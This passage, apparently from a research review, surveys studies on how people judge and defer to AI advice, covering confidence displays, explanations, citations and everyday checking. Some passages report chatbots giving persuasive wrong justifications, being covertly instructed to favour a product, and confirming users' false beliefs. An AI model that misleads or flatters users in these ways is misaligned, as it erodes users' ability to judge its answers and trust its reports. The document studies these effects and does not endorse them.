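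Predicting a product's sales meets both conditions. Diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films fail the condition about a personal approach, even though AI is at least as good as people at both. Running an experiment with human participants may not need much of a personal approach, but people had not yet seen AI do it well. The two conditions cover Castelo and colleagues' dating advertisements and Longoni and colleagues' patients. They also explain why people can disagree about the same system. A recruiter may see ranking CVs as a routine job that software does better, while an applicant thinks her CV deserves individual attention.

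One weakness is that the coders rated the settings, while the theory is about what participants believed. One person may want a film recommendation that fits her mood, and another may be happy with whatever is popular. Two studies with the same rating could therefore have had participants with very different beliefs. The pooled results show that the ratings predict people's preferences, but not that the two beliefs cause those preferences. Experiments that change the beliefs directly, such as those that described medical AI as personalised, provide better evidence of causation.

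The two meta-analyses also seem to conflict on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to them, while Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. Both findings could be right if people like robots for impersonal jobs that robots do well but dislike them in settings such as public safety. Qin and colleagues also found stronger aversion in countries with more education and internet use, which makes it hard to explain aversion by unfamiliarity with technology alone.

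The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, which found that people generally preferred human recommendations when they had to decide whether to follow them, though less so when the matter had little personal relevance. People who only evaluated the advice showed no significant preference for human or AI content. For instance, people were more likely to adopt a health plan that a human recommended, but they rated AI-generated plans just as highly when they didn't have to act on them.

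This seems to conflict with the investment experiments described earlier, in which AI advice changed people's decisions about as much as human advice did. The results may differ because adopting a health plan means committing to a recommendation, while an investor can move part of the way toward a suggested sum without accepting or rejecting it outright.

### Moral advice

Moral questions usually have no agreed right answer, so a user can't easily check the record of someone or something that gives moral advice. Many people also want such advice from someone who has lived a human life. Christian Terwiesch, a professor at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, told Knowledge at Wharton that people look for somebody who has loved and suffered, and asked how a computer could relate to human struggle.

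His own research suggests that people resist such advice less than this implies. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answer 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in Appiah's style. In a pilot study, lay people, business students and a small panel of academics and clergy compared its answers with Appiah's without knowing who had written which. They preferred the AI's answer 57 percent of the time.

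The main experiment randomly assigned 642 lay people to one of three groups:

| What participants saw | Question | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or an AI? | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | Which advice is more useful to the reader? | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | Which advice is more useful to the reader? | 53.7% |

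Meincke and colleagues interpret the rise from 27.4 to 46.8 percent as a sign that people become less averse to AI once they see how good its advice is. But they acknowledge that the question also changed. A man may find the chatbot's answer more useful and still want to talk to a person about his affair. The experiment can't show how much of the rise came from reading the advice and how much from the new question.

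The comparison between the two groups that saw the answers is sounder, because only the labels differed. Naming the sources reduced the AI's share by about 7 points, so the penalty for being a machine is real but much smaller than the 27.4 percent figure suggests. The AI also did worse on four dilemmas, including one about moving unattended beach gear, once people could read its advice. These dilemmas were less emotional, and Appiah said clearly what to do while the AI was more abstract.

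The experiment measured quality by what readers found useful. Terwiesch said that Appiah, in emails about the results, attributed them to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". If so, readers may have liked its advice because it was close to what they already thought. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found something similar in a survey experiment. Participants considered advice from a nurse more credible than advice from AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more than the source. A source that mostly tells people what they expect could gain their approval without giving them better advice.

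Other experiments on labels have had mixed results. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated ChatGPT's advice as less effective, less authentic and lower in quality when they knew its source than when they thought another online worker had written it. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, which covered personal and societal problems, found that people thought less of the AI as an author but not of its advice. Knowing the source also doesn't necessarily protect people from bad advice. The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users judgment more than people think* describes research in which ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influenced people even when they knew it came from a chatbot.

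### Stable preferences and beliefs about capability

These experiments suggest that whether people accept an algorithm's advice depends more on the situation than on the traits researchers have measured. In the weight-guessing experiment, people who were better with numbers relied more on the algorithm, but the correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation between people. Age made no detectable difference. By contrast, letting people adjust the forecasts raised the share who chose a model from 32 to 76 percent. The experiments can't rule out that algorithm aversion is a fixed trait, because none of them followed the same people across many tasks and many years.

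Much of the evidence fits the idea that people respond to what they think a machine can do. They lose confidence when they see it fail, rely on it more when they hear that it understands emotions, and choose it over a doctor when they know it performs better. The decline in aversion over time also fits, since people judged AI's competence less negatively as AI improved. But this trend comes from comparing different experiments with different people, and the systems studied also changed, so it isn't direct evidence that individuals changed their minds.

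Beliefs about capability don't fully explain whose advice people prefer. In the medical experiments, people preferred a human provider to an equally competent AI. Part of the reason may be a preference for dealing with a person, which can persist even when an AI's better performance outweighs it. A woman might ask her priest about her marriage because he has known her family for 20 years and will still be there if his advice turns out badly. She could prefer to ask him while correctly believing that a chatbot would give equally wise advice.

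Resistance that comes from doubts about AI's capability should fall as people use better systems, though it may return after a visible failure. Resistance that comes from wanting to deal with a person could last much longer. Meincke and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and 2025 with a model that is now old, and have said they are curious whether the results would change today. A repeat of the study could ask all three groups whom they would rather consult and, if they have seen the answers, whose advice is more useful. This would show whether people who think the AI's advice is better still want to hear it from a human.

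## The signs by which users judge a machine's credibility

Suppose a woman who takes blood pressure tablets asks two chatbots whether she can also take ibuprofen. One says it is safe, and the other tells her to avoid it. She knows no pharmacology, so she can't choose between them by thinking about the drugs. Goldman (2001) called this the novice/2-expert problem in *Experts*. The question is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

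Goldman thought a novice could look for evidence about the experts themselves. When two eyewitnesses contradict each other, for example, a juror who didn't see the crime can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, lists the five kinds of evidence Goldman proposed. Each has some equivalent for an algorithm, but an ordinary user can't always get it.

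| Evidence about an expert | Equivalent for an algorithm | Can an ordinary user get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments, especially replies to a rival's objections | The explanation that comes with an answer | Yes, but she may be unable to judge it |
| Agreement of other experts | The same answer from other models | Yes, but she can't easily tell whether the models are independent |
| Credentials, meaning appraisal by people who can judge experts | Test results, certification or a regulator's approval | Sometimes, though seldom for her kind of question |
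| Interests and biases | The company's business model and its instructions to the system | She may know the first but rarely sees the second |
| Track record | Past answers to similar questions | Yes for a navigation app she uses every day, rarely for a medical chatbot |

Levy doubts that novices can use such evidence without already having some expertise. A smooth reply to an objection shows only that someone debates well, so an industry lobbyist may seem to win an argument with a climate scientist. The problem is worse with a chatbot, which can argue fluently for either side on request.

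Agreement between two models, like agreement between a user and a machine, is stronger evidence that an answer is right when their errors are independent. Suppose two chatbots are each right on 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, so an answer they agree on is 94 percent likely to be right. If they are both wrong on 12 questions instead, they will agree on 84 and be right on 72 of those, which lowers the likelihood to 86 percent.

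Models from different companies can share errors because they learn from much of the same text. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, describe "imitative falsehoods", false statements that a model repeats because they are common in its training data. If thousands of web pages contain the same myth about ibuprofen, chatbots from two different companies may both repeat it.

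Goldman argued that an expert who would agree with a second expert no matter what adds no weight to the second expert's opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not true in general. Even someone who accepts it can give some weight to sources that are partly independent. In the second case above, the chatbots share most of their errors, yet their agreement still raises the probability from 80 to 86 percent. A user, however, doesn't know which case she is in.

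A company can also instruct a chatbot to favour a product, as experimenters did with the two index funds, and the user normally can't see the instruction.

Levy concludes that people mostly use Goldman's criteria to extend their trust from familiar sources to new ones, which works only if they trusted the right sources to begin with. For example, a patient who trusts her hospital may trust a chatbot it recommends. Levy's pessimism is less convincing when applied to the track records of machines. Testers can ask a chatbot thousands of questions with known answers, which they could hardly do with a doctor, and a patient can understand a score of 98 out of 100 without knowing any pharmacology.

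A user deciding whether to trust a system needs to know how it scores on questions like hers. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* warns of a "fallacy of composition", in which people take success at one task as proof of broader ability. For example, a system that detects pneumonia well on chest scans may miss rarer diseases.

### The machine heuristic and epistemic vigilance

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey of 1,000 American AI users. Searching online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common ways of checking an answer, while comparing several chatbots was among the least common. These checks take time, and people often rely on quicker signs.

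The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar named one of these shortcuts the machine heuristic, the assumption that an answer is objective and precise because a machine produced it. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment whose results fit this idea. Fifty participants played a quiz with several AI agents. They saw each question and only the opening words of the agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later. When the opening was moderately confident, participants relied on the agent for 59 to 60 percent of questions in mathematics and algebra, compared with 50 to 53 percent in philosophy, religion and law.

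Participants never saw the answers, so the mathematical ones can't have looked better. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of chatbots as calculating machines, but they didn't test this. Participants may also have thought an algebra problem would be harder to look up than a religious term.

Zhou and colleagues found the preference ironic because language models were completing text, not doing calculations. The preference looks more reasonable now that mathematicians use AI to prove famous conjectures. But the machine heuristic can't help anyone tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, since the same machine produced both.

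People have defences against misinformation. In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues described epistemic vigilance, which includes checking whether the source is competent and honest and whether the content fits what one already knows. Levy cites their work to support the view that people don't accept testimony automatically. Vigilance is harder with a chatbot, because people often ask it about things they don't know enough to check. They may then judge an answer by how it is presented.

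The way an answer is presented helps users judge it only if the 
presentation accompanies a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right on 80 of 100 questions and sounds sure on 76 of those 80. If it also sounds sure on 10 of its 20 wrong answers, a sure answer is 88 percent likely to be right and an unsure one only 29 percent. If it sounds sure on 19 of the 20, both kinds of answer are 80 percent likely to be right, so the user learns nothing from its tone.

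### Expressed confidence

People pay close attention to how sure a machine sounds. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, also with 50 people, participants relied on answers with strongly confident openings 95 percent of the time and on answers with doubtful ones, such as "It could be", 10 percent of the time. They relied on answers with moderate phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure", about five percentage points more often when the agent was usually hesitant than when it was usually certain.

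Adjusting for an agent's habits is sensible, because "pretty sure" suggests some doubt when it comes from a source that is usually certain. This adjustment also means that people may rely differently on two systems that are equally accurate when they use the same phrase. Some factors unrelated to accuracy also affected how much people relied on a system. For example, greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" increased reliance slightly.

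A language model also has a kind of internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this with users' confidence. In its experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured how often a right answer received a higher probability than a wrong one, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. With the models' ordinary explanations, it happened about 60 percent of the time for participants' estimates and 75 to 78 percent of the time for the models' internal probabilities.

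The explanations therefore left out useful information the models contained. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' estimates better separated right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

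The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and the researchers selected questions that the models answered correctly only 50 to 63 percent of the time. The gap may be smaller or larger with current systems. But the experiments show that expressed confidence would be a good sign if its wording followed a well-calibrated internal probability. A user who hears "I'm sure" can't tell whether the developer has designed the system to work this way.

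Warren and colleagues tested confidence displays in an experiment with 5,151 American AI users in June 2025. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots included a high or low confidence label, a confidence figure of 85 or 30 percent, or wording that suggested confidence or doubt.

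On a five-point scale of accuracy, participants rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63. Answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77, and those shown with low confidence averaged 3.62. The confidence display, which the researchers had assigned at random, affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right. Both differences were small, even though one wrong answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Users also disagree about what such displays mean. In interviews, some took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer.

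### The quality of the justification

Sergeeva and colleagues studied justifications in 2023, using arguments from an early version of ChatGPT. They asked 300 Americans to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). Participants could change each rating after seeing the verdict of a simulated AI fact-checker, which was wrong about five of the statements. One group saw only the verdicts. Another also saw poor explanations, which were vague, irrelevant (about cats when the statement was about people) or supported the opposite conclusion. A third group saw the verdicts with plausible explanations.

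Depending on the statement, 43 to 67 percent of people who saw only a verdict moved towards it. The range was 41 to 79 percent with poor explanations and 49 to 89 percent with plausible ones. Of those who saw poor explanations, 42 percent complained about the quality of the advice, yet as a group they moved about as much as people who saw no explanation. Some may have assumed the machine was right anyway. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a medical study in which some participants saw explanations that contradicted known facts and commented that "the model must know something I don't".

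These percentages include people who moved by a single point, and participants had little incentive to be accurate. The effect on each group's overall opinion is more worrying. Five statements received wrong verdicts, and each group's overall opinion was initially right on three of them. It became wrong on all three when the verdicts came with plausible explanations, on one when the explanations were poor, and on none when the verdicts had no explanation.

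People therefore respond to the quality of a justification, at least when it is good. But ChatGPT had written plausible arguments both for and against each statement, so participants could not use plausibility to tell which side was right. A participant who tried to evaluate the advice by reading an argument carefully could still find it convincing and be misled.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The table shows how often participants' answers matched the AI's.

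| What came with the AI's answer | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations without sources increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

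Contradictions within an explanation were a better sign. In one explanation, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent of the time when it was consistent. This comparison rests on only three contradictory explanations, which the researchers hadn't planned but found in the AI's responses.

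Only wrong answers in the experiment came with contradictions, so anyone who noticed one had good evidence that the answer was wrong. Consistency was much weaker evidence that an answer was right, because nine of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were also consistent.

### Visible reasoning

Many chatbots now display steps of reasoning, or a summary of them, before their final answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that these displays make a system look like a thinker that people could delegate judgements to, and that people then do so because they believe the machine is superior. The paper has no new data on either claim, and it doesn't argue that visible reasoning always increases deference.

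The paper's evidence comes from other people's studies, mostly of explanations in general. In one, by Xu and colleagues, explanations made lay people more likely to follow an AI uncritically when diagnosing skin conditions, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes. The paper also claims that even a random explanation can create trust, but the experiment it cites tested random citations, which contained no reasoning.

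Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine regarded its responses as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, and some of them mentioned its step-by-step working in mathematics. This interpretation is mistaken if the text justifies the answer without reflecting how the model produced it.

A chatbot's steps can still help users check its answer. In Warren and colleagues' physics problem, the wrong answer multiplied force by mass to get acceleration instead of dividing. Anyone who remembered Newton's second law could have caught the error. Yet the researchers found no sign that participants who saw a confidence display distinguished right from wrong answers better in physics than in gardening or medicine, where the chatbot showed no steps.

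Visible steps therefore help a user evaluate an answer only if she can check them. Otherwise they are just another plausible-sounding justification. None of these experiments compared identical answers with and without a model's reasoning displayed, so they can't show whether displaying it makes users better or worse at spotting errors.

### Citations

A citation can lead a user to evidence outside the chatbot, but it may also impress people who never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, while others saw citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

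In one study, people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they had citations, and one citation had about the same effect as five. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. They checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10 percent, although checking only required moving the mouse over a number to see a web address. The researchers had found the relevant citations by searching the web for pages that matched the finished answer, so the chatbot hadn't used them as sources.

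Participants who checked citations trusted the answers less. Sceptical people may have checked more often, or what they found may have lowered their trust. Checking does seem to have removed the benefit of random, irrelevant citations, since answers with such citations were trusted no more, once checked, than answers without citations.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones when there was no explanation. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which chatbots' sources are not always. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who were given sources but opened none. Part of this difference may reflect the kind of person who opens sources, and most people who opened one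 still gave the wrong answer.

A sign that helps people reject wrong answers doesn't always improve their overall accuracy. If participants responded the same way to an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, they would get about 69 percent of questions right with sources alone, 72 percent with explanations alone and 74 percent with both. Accuracy would be higher with explanations alone than with sources alone because explanations make people accept more answers, most of which would be right. Participants would get 90 percent right if they accepted every answer.

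Citations may work better when they are easier to inspect. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports experiments with a data-analysis chatbot whose citations opened a window showing the steps and results behind a claim. Participants who had these citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who saw no explanation. Source icons made little difference in Warren and colleagues' experiment, but participants there saw the icons only in a screenshot and couldn't open them.

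A citation indicates that an answer is accurate if the cited page is reliable and supports the claim, but users have to open the page to check. Few people do this in everyday searches. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites research by Chapekis and colleagues (2026) in which fewer than 1 percent of people clicked through from Google's AI summaries to the source. If a woman who takes blood pressure tablets asks two chatbots about ibuprofen and opens a link to her own hospital's advice, she can rely on the hospital instead of deciding which chatbot is more credible.

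## How people assess advice in everyday use

People in everyday life decide what to ask, where to ask it and whether to check the answer, whereas in most experiments on automated advice the researchers choose the question and give participants the answer. Researchers have studied these everyday decisions by interviewing users, watching them at work and analysing records of their conversations with chatbots.

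People in these studies judged automated advice by its credibility (how likely it was to be right) and its appropriateness (whether a machine should be giving advice on the matter at all). For example, a teacher may believe a chatbot would mark essays as accurately as she does and still think marking them is her job.

### Five relationships with AI

Yang and Ma (2026), in *Towards a typology of epistemic relationships in human–AI interaction*, analysed interviews with 31 academics from different regions and disciplines about their use of AI in research and teaching. They coded how each academic assessed AI, what kind of trust the academic placed in it, and how the academic's standing as a source of knowledge compared with the AI's. They also recorded the tasks the academics used AI for and the metaphors they used to describe it. From this analysis, Yang and Ma identified five types of relationship,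 which the table illustrates with an invented historian.

| Relationship | Roughly what it means | The historian |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic abstention | Keeping AI out of the work | Reads a family's private letters without asking any system about them |
| Instrumental reliance | Using AI as a tool for a narrow job | Has it format her footnotes |
| Contingent delegation | Handing over a task on certain conditions | Lets it translate Dutch letters, but has a colleague check each passage she quotes |
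| Co-agency collaboration | Working out ideas together with the AI | Argues with it about why a town's trade collapsed, and changes her explanation |
| Authority displacement | Letting the AI's judgement take the place of a person's | Accepts its date for a manuscript over her own |

Authority displacement resembles preemption, while instrumental reliance needs hardly any deference, because the historian can check for herself whether a footnote is formatted correctly. *Faculty Orientations Shape Adoption of AI in Research and Teaching* (2026), a survey of university teachers, includes real examples of narrow use. One respondent had used ChatGPT only to help set up a work computer. Another wrote that AI "wasn't a magic bullet" but had eventually pointed the way to an answer.

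The five types describe how someone uses AI for a particular task, so one person can belong to several. In an earlier version of the work, *Classifying Epistemic Relationships in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Yang and Ma concluded that these roles change and depend on context. The historian could go through all five in a week, and her reasons could differ from task to task. She might have a colleague check the translations because she doubts their accuracy, but read the private letters herself because she thinks that is a historian's job. Better software would give her a reason to drop the translation checks, but she might still read the letters herself.

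Interviews with 31 academics can't show how common each relationship is, and academics assess claims for a living, so other people may defer more readily. The interviews also rely on people's descriptions of their own behaviour, which may be inaccurate. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) defines relational dissonance as a gap between what people take an AI system to be and how they deal with it, and finds that users mostly don't notice the gap during a conversation.

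The participants in that research were knowledge workers, some of whom began by giving the AI an expert role while intending to stay in charge themselves. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* reports that these initial arrangements rarely lasted, partly because the system kept adapting its responses to the user. For example, a historian might think of her chatbot as a kind of typewriter but, an hour into a conversation, ask it which chapter to cut. She might still describe it as a typewriter if an interviewer asked her about it the next day.

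### Asking a less trusted source

People don't always consult the source they trust most. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students thought aloud as they chose between pairs of explanations of electrical engineering topics, one from a human source and one from an AI. Some of the explanations were wrong. The students first saw the explanations without source labels, and later with correct labels in one round and swapped labels in another.

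The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, because they had taught the material and knew where students struggled. But students often avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They thought AI hallucinated and was weak at mathematics, but used it anyway because it was always available and nobody would judge them. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one said. Another admitted to using it "way more than I probably should".

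Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on how competent a source seems, that reliance depends on access and the social consequences of asking, and that the two may operate independently. Eight interviews are too few to support that conclusion. The comparison task recorded which explanations students believed, but the evidence about reliance comes mostly from students' own accounts of whom they ask. A student can also ask a chatbot a question without relying on the answer, for example by checking it in a textbook before acting on it.

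The interviews help explain a result from Musso and Kappes's investment experiments, in which people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human advisor. Participants in those experiments could choose the human without waiting for office hours or admitting ignorance to a teacher. When the more trusted source is harder to ask, trust may poorly predict whom people consult.

In *New contexts, old heuristics*, Xu, Le and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar attraction among 52 people aged 18 to 24, half of them in Bangalore and half in the New York area. Between May and July 2023, the researchers collected diaries of what participants found trustworthy online, visited them where they lived and interviewed some of them again remotely. Many participants were afraid of embarrassing themselves, provoking a public backlash or asking too much of their friends. They saw generative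 AI as a place to ask questions and test ideas without those risks.

These young people judged chatbots with shortcuts they had learned on search engines and social media, which led them to overestimate both the AI and themselves. One such shortcut, well known from earlier research, is to check what other people think of a post. That would work badly with a chatbot because nobody else sees the answers in a private conversation, so there are no comments to expose a mistake as there may be under a video.

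Xu and colleagues also found that participants cared whether something was trustworthy only in certain states of mind. When they were passing the time, which was how they spent most of their hours online, they didn't check, although they knew how. The participants lived in or near large cities, including Bangalore, which is known for its technology industry, so they may have been more at ease with AI than most people their age. The fieldwork took place when chatbots were new, and habits may have changed since.

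A source that is easy to ask can become influential even if people accept only some of its answers. Suppose a student asks her teaching assistant two questions a term and believes every answer, but asks a chatbot two questions a night and believes half the answers. She will learn more of what she believes about the course from the chatbot than from the teaching assistant.

### Links, surprises and second chances

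The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed people in the United States and India who followed the news and used a chatbot at least once a week. Participants shared their screens, described what they were doing and showed the interviewers some of their past conversations. According to CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, many participants spoke of chatbots as "reading" and "thinking", and often assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, so they expected its answer to match those pages.

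Even when a chatbot retrieves a page before answering, it can misstate the page's contents. Few interviewees checked every time, and one American said there was no need to because "you can always double check if you want to". Many judged the answer by glancing at the names of the linked sites, which is consistent with the low click rates found in experiments on citations.

Trusting a citation without checking it makes more sense with a newspaper than with a chatbot. If an article misquotes a public report, any of its thousands of readers may notice and complain, so a reader who never checks benefits from those who do. A chatbot writes its answer for one person, and if she doesn't open the link, probably nobody will compare the answer with its source.

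Interviewees checked answers mainly when something surprised them or when a mistake would have serious consequences. People asking about legal rights, for instance, confirmed the answer with a government site or a law firm. One American relied fully on chatbots only for things that didn't matter much. An interviewee in India checked ChatGPT's answers about gold prices against what they already thought.

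CNTI attributes checking surprising answers to confirmation bias, but it can also be a sensible way to save effort. In the earlier example of a 90 percent accurate machine and a 70 percent accurate user, the 34 disagreements in 100 questions include 7 of the machine's 10 errors. By checking only those 34 answers, the user could catch most of the errors with about a third of the work. She would miss the 3 errors she shares with the machine, and its agreement would make her more confident in those wrong answers.

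The method also requires users to have their own opinion. One interviewee asked about college football and got the previous year's schedule, and others noticed that the linked articles were out of date. They caught these problems because they already knew the subject well. Someone who knows nothing about a subject has few expectations to check an answer against.

In CNTI's interviews, comparing two chatbots seemed to be the most common way of checking advice, but the American users surveyed by Warren and colleagues reported it as one of their least common methods. The survey is better evidence about frequency, because CNTI chose its interviewees for variety and warns against generalising about how often people do things.

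Well over half of the people CNTI interviewed had received wrong information from a chatbot at least once, yet they kept using it. They had little patience with the news media, but when a chatbot made a mistake, they told it so and asked again. This seems to contradict the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err. People may forgive a chatbot's mistakes more easily because they can correct it, much as they were more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts. But CNTI recruited only people who used chatbots every week, which excluded anyone who had given up on them after a bad answer.

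### Authority without evidence in India

Kapania, Siy and colleagues interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459 for *Because AI is 100% right and safe* (2022), which was published before ChatGPT existed. Of the survey respondents, 79.2 percent indicated that they accepted AI decisions. The researchers called this AI authority, meaning a legitimised power to influence people's actions that doesn't require adequate evidence of the system's capabilities. Lustig and Nardi's definition also includes legitimacy, but doesn't specify whether users have such evidence.

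*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) describes some likely sources of this authority. Its respondents had high hopes that AI would raise living standards, and said that people saw public AI projects as a modern cure for old inefficiencies in delivering services. AI also seemed neutral and free of human involvement, which would appeal to someone who expects officials to favour their own communities. An AI system has no community of its own to favour, but its data may still reflect those officials' past decisions.

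The same respondents said that users in India could see little of the inputs, behaviour or outcomes of AI systems. Some people may therefore have accepted AI without evidence because none was available. Their acceptance was still poorly supported, but not necessarily because they lacked curiosity.

Kapania and colleagues found four attitudes that left users vulnerable: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. Suppose a lending app has the wrong income on file for a shopkeeper and refuses him a loan. If he has faith in the app, he assumes the refusal was justified. If he is forgiving, he recognises the mistake but expects the app to work better next time. If he blames himself, he thinks he must have filled in the form badly. If he is grateful, he may be glad to have been considered at all when no bank would consider him. In each case he is less likely to complain, and the lender may never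 learn that its data are wrong.

Self-blame is sometimes justified. Someone who forgets to tell a chatbot about their kidney disease is partly responsible if it gives them bad advice about ibuprofen. Self-blame becomes a problem when people blame themselves for every error, because they then never count one against the system. In Zoho's survey of 1,000 working Indians, *The AI trust index* (2026), one in four said they would blame themselves if an AI tool gave them wrong medical advice. This is weak evidence, since Zoho sells software with AI in it and the question was hypothetical.

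The 79.2 percent figure is based on what people said they accepted, and it covers decisions, which users sometimes can't refuse. All the respondents were in India, so the figure can't show that Indians accept AI more readily than other people do. In the CNTI interviews, the Americans were forgiving too, which suggests that at least one of the four attitudes isn't unique to India.

### Statements that place the AI above the user

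Conversation records show what people write to a chatbot when no researcher is asking them questions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model removed those with little bearing on the research, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest.

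One of the ratings used four levels to measure "authority projection", which means treating the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or final.

| Level | How the user treats the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or an equal, with whom she can freely disagree | |
| Mild | Occasionally as an authority on a particular subject | "you're the expert on this" |
| Moderate | Regularly as having better judgement than her own | "you know better than me" |
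| Severe | As a sovereign or divine authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

Using a chatbot heavily or asking it for facts doesn't by itself count as deference. Mild deference is close to treating the system as what Jäger calls an epistemic authority, and a user can be right to treat a good system this way. Sharma and colleagues don't consider deference harmful in itself, and note that people commonly and properly treat doctors as authorities. They worry that a user who looks up to an AI may more easily adopt false beliefs, or make judgements and choices that go against her own values.

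In one group of severe cases, users called the AI "Master", "owner" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions. They deferred to it about their daily routines, relationships, money and physical safety, sometimes in conversations of more than 100 messages.

Severe authority projection was rare. It occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000, but notably less often than signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis, which appeared in about one conversation in 300. That means between 150 and 5,000 of the 1.5 million conversations contained severe authority projection. In a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the researchers' illustrative figure, even the lower rate would mean 10,000 such conversations a day.

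Less extreme ways of handing over judgement were more common, especially in personal matters. The researchers flagged conversations in which the AI might be confirming false beliefs or the user was letting it make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one of these problems to a moderate or severe degree, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. Programmers can check code by running it, but someone who asks a chatbot to "tell me if I'm a good person" has no similar way to test the answer.

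Conversations in which users treated the AI as a higher authority were also more likely to contain signs of actual harm, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message the AI had written. Treating the AI this way may make harm more likely. But some users write more about themselves than others, and those who openly declare their submission to a chatbot may also be more likely to tell it later what they did.

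The ratings can miss deference. If a woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen, reads the answer and follows it, she has deferred completely, but her conversation would probably be rated "none". People rarely say that they accept a dictionary's definitions, and the same may be true of a chatbot whose answers they take for granted. The wording of a conversation can also suggest more deference than there is. "You're the expert" may be a joke or a way of coaxing out a better answer, and some of the users who asked the AI to "punish" them may have been acting out a fantasy. Researchers can't always tell whether someone deferred without knowing what they did afterwards.

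The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because on a four-level scale a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The initial screening also lost slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The frequencies are therefore best read as rough estimates for one company's users in one week.

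Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users gave feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe problems became more common over that period, and users gave conversations with these problems a thumbs-up more often than usual. The researchers don't know why the problems increased. People may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have started sending feedback.

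### When credible advice seems out of place

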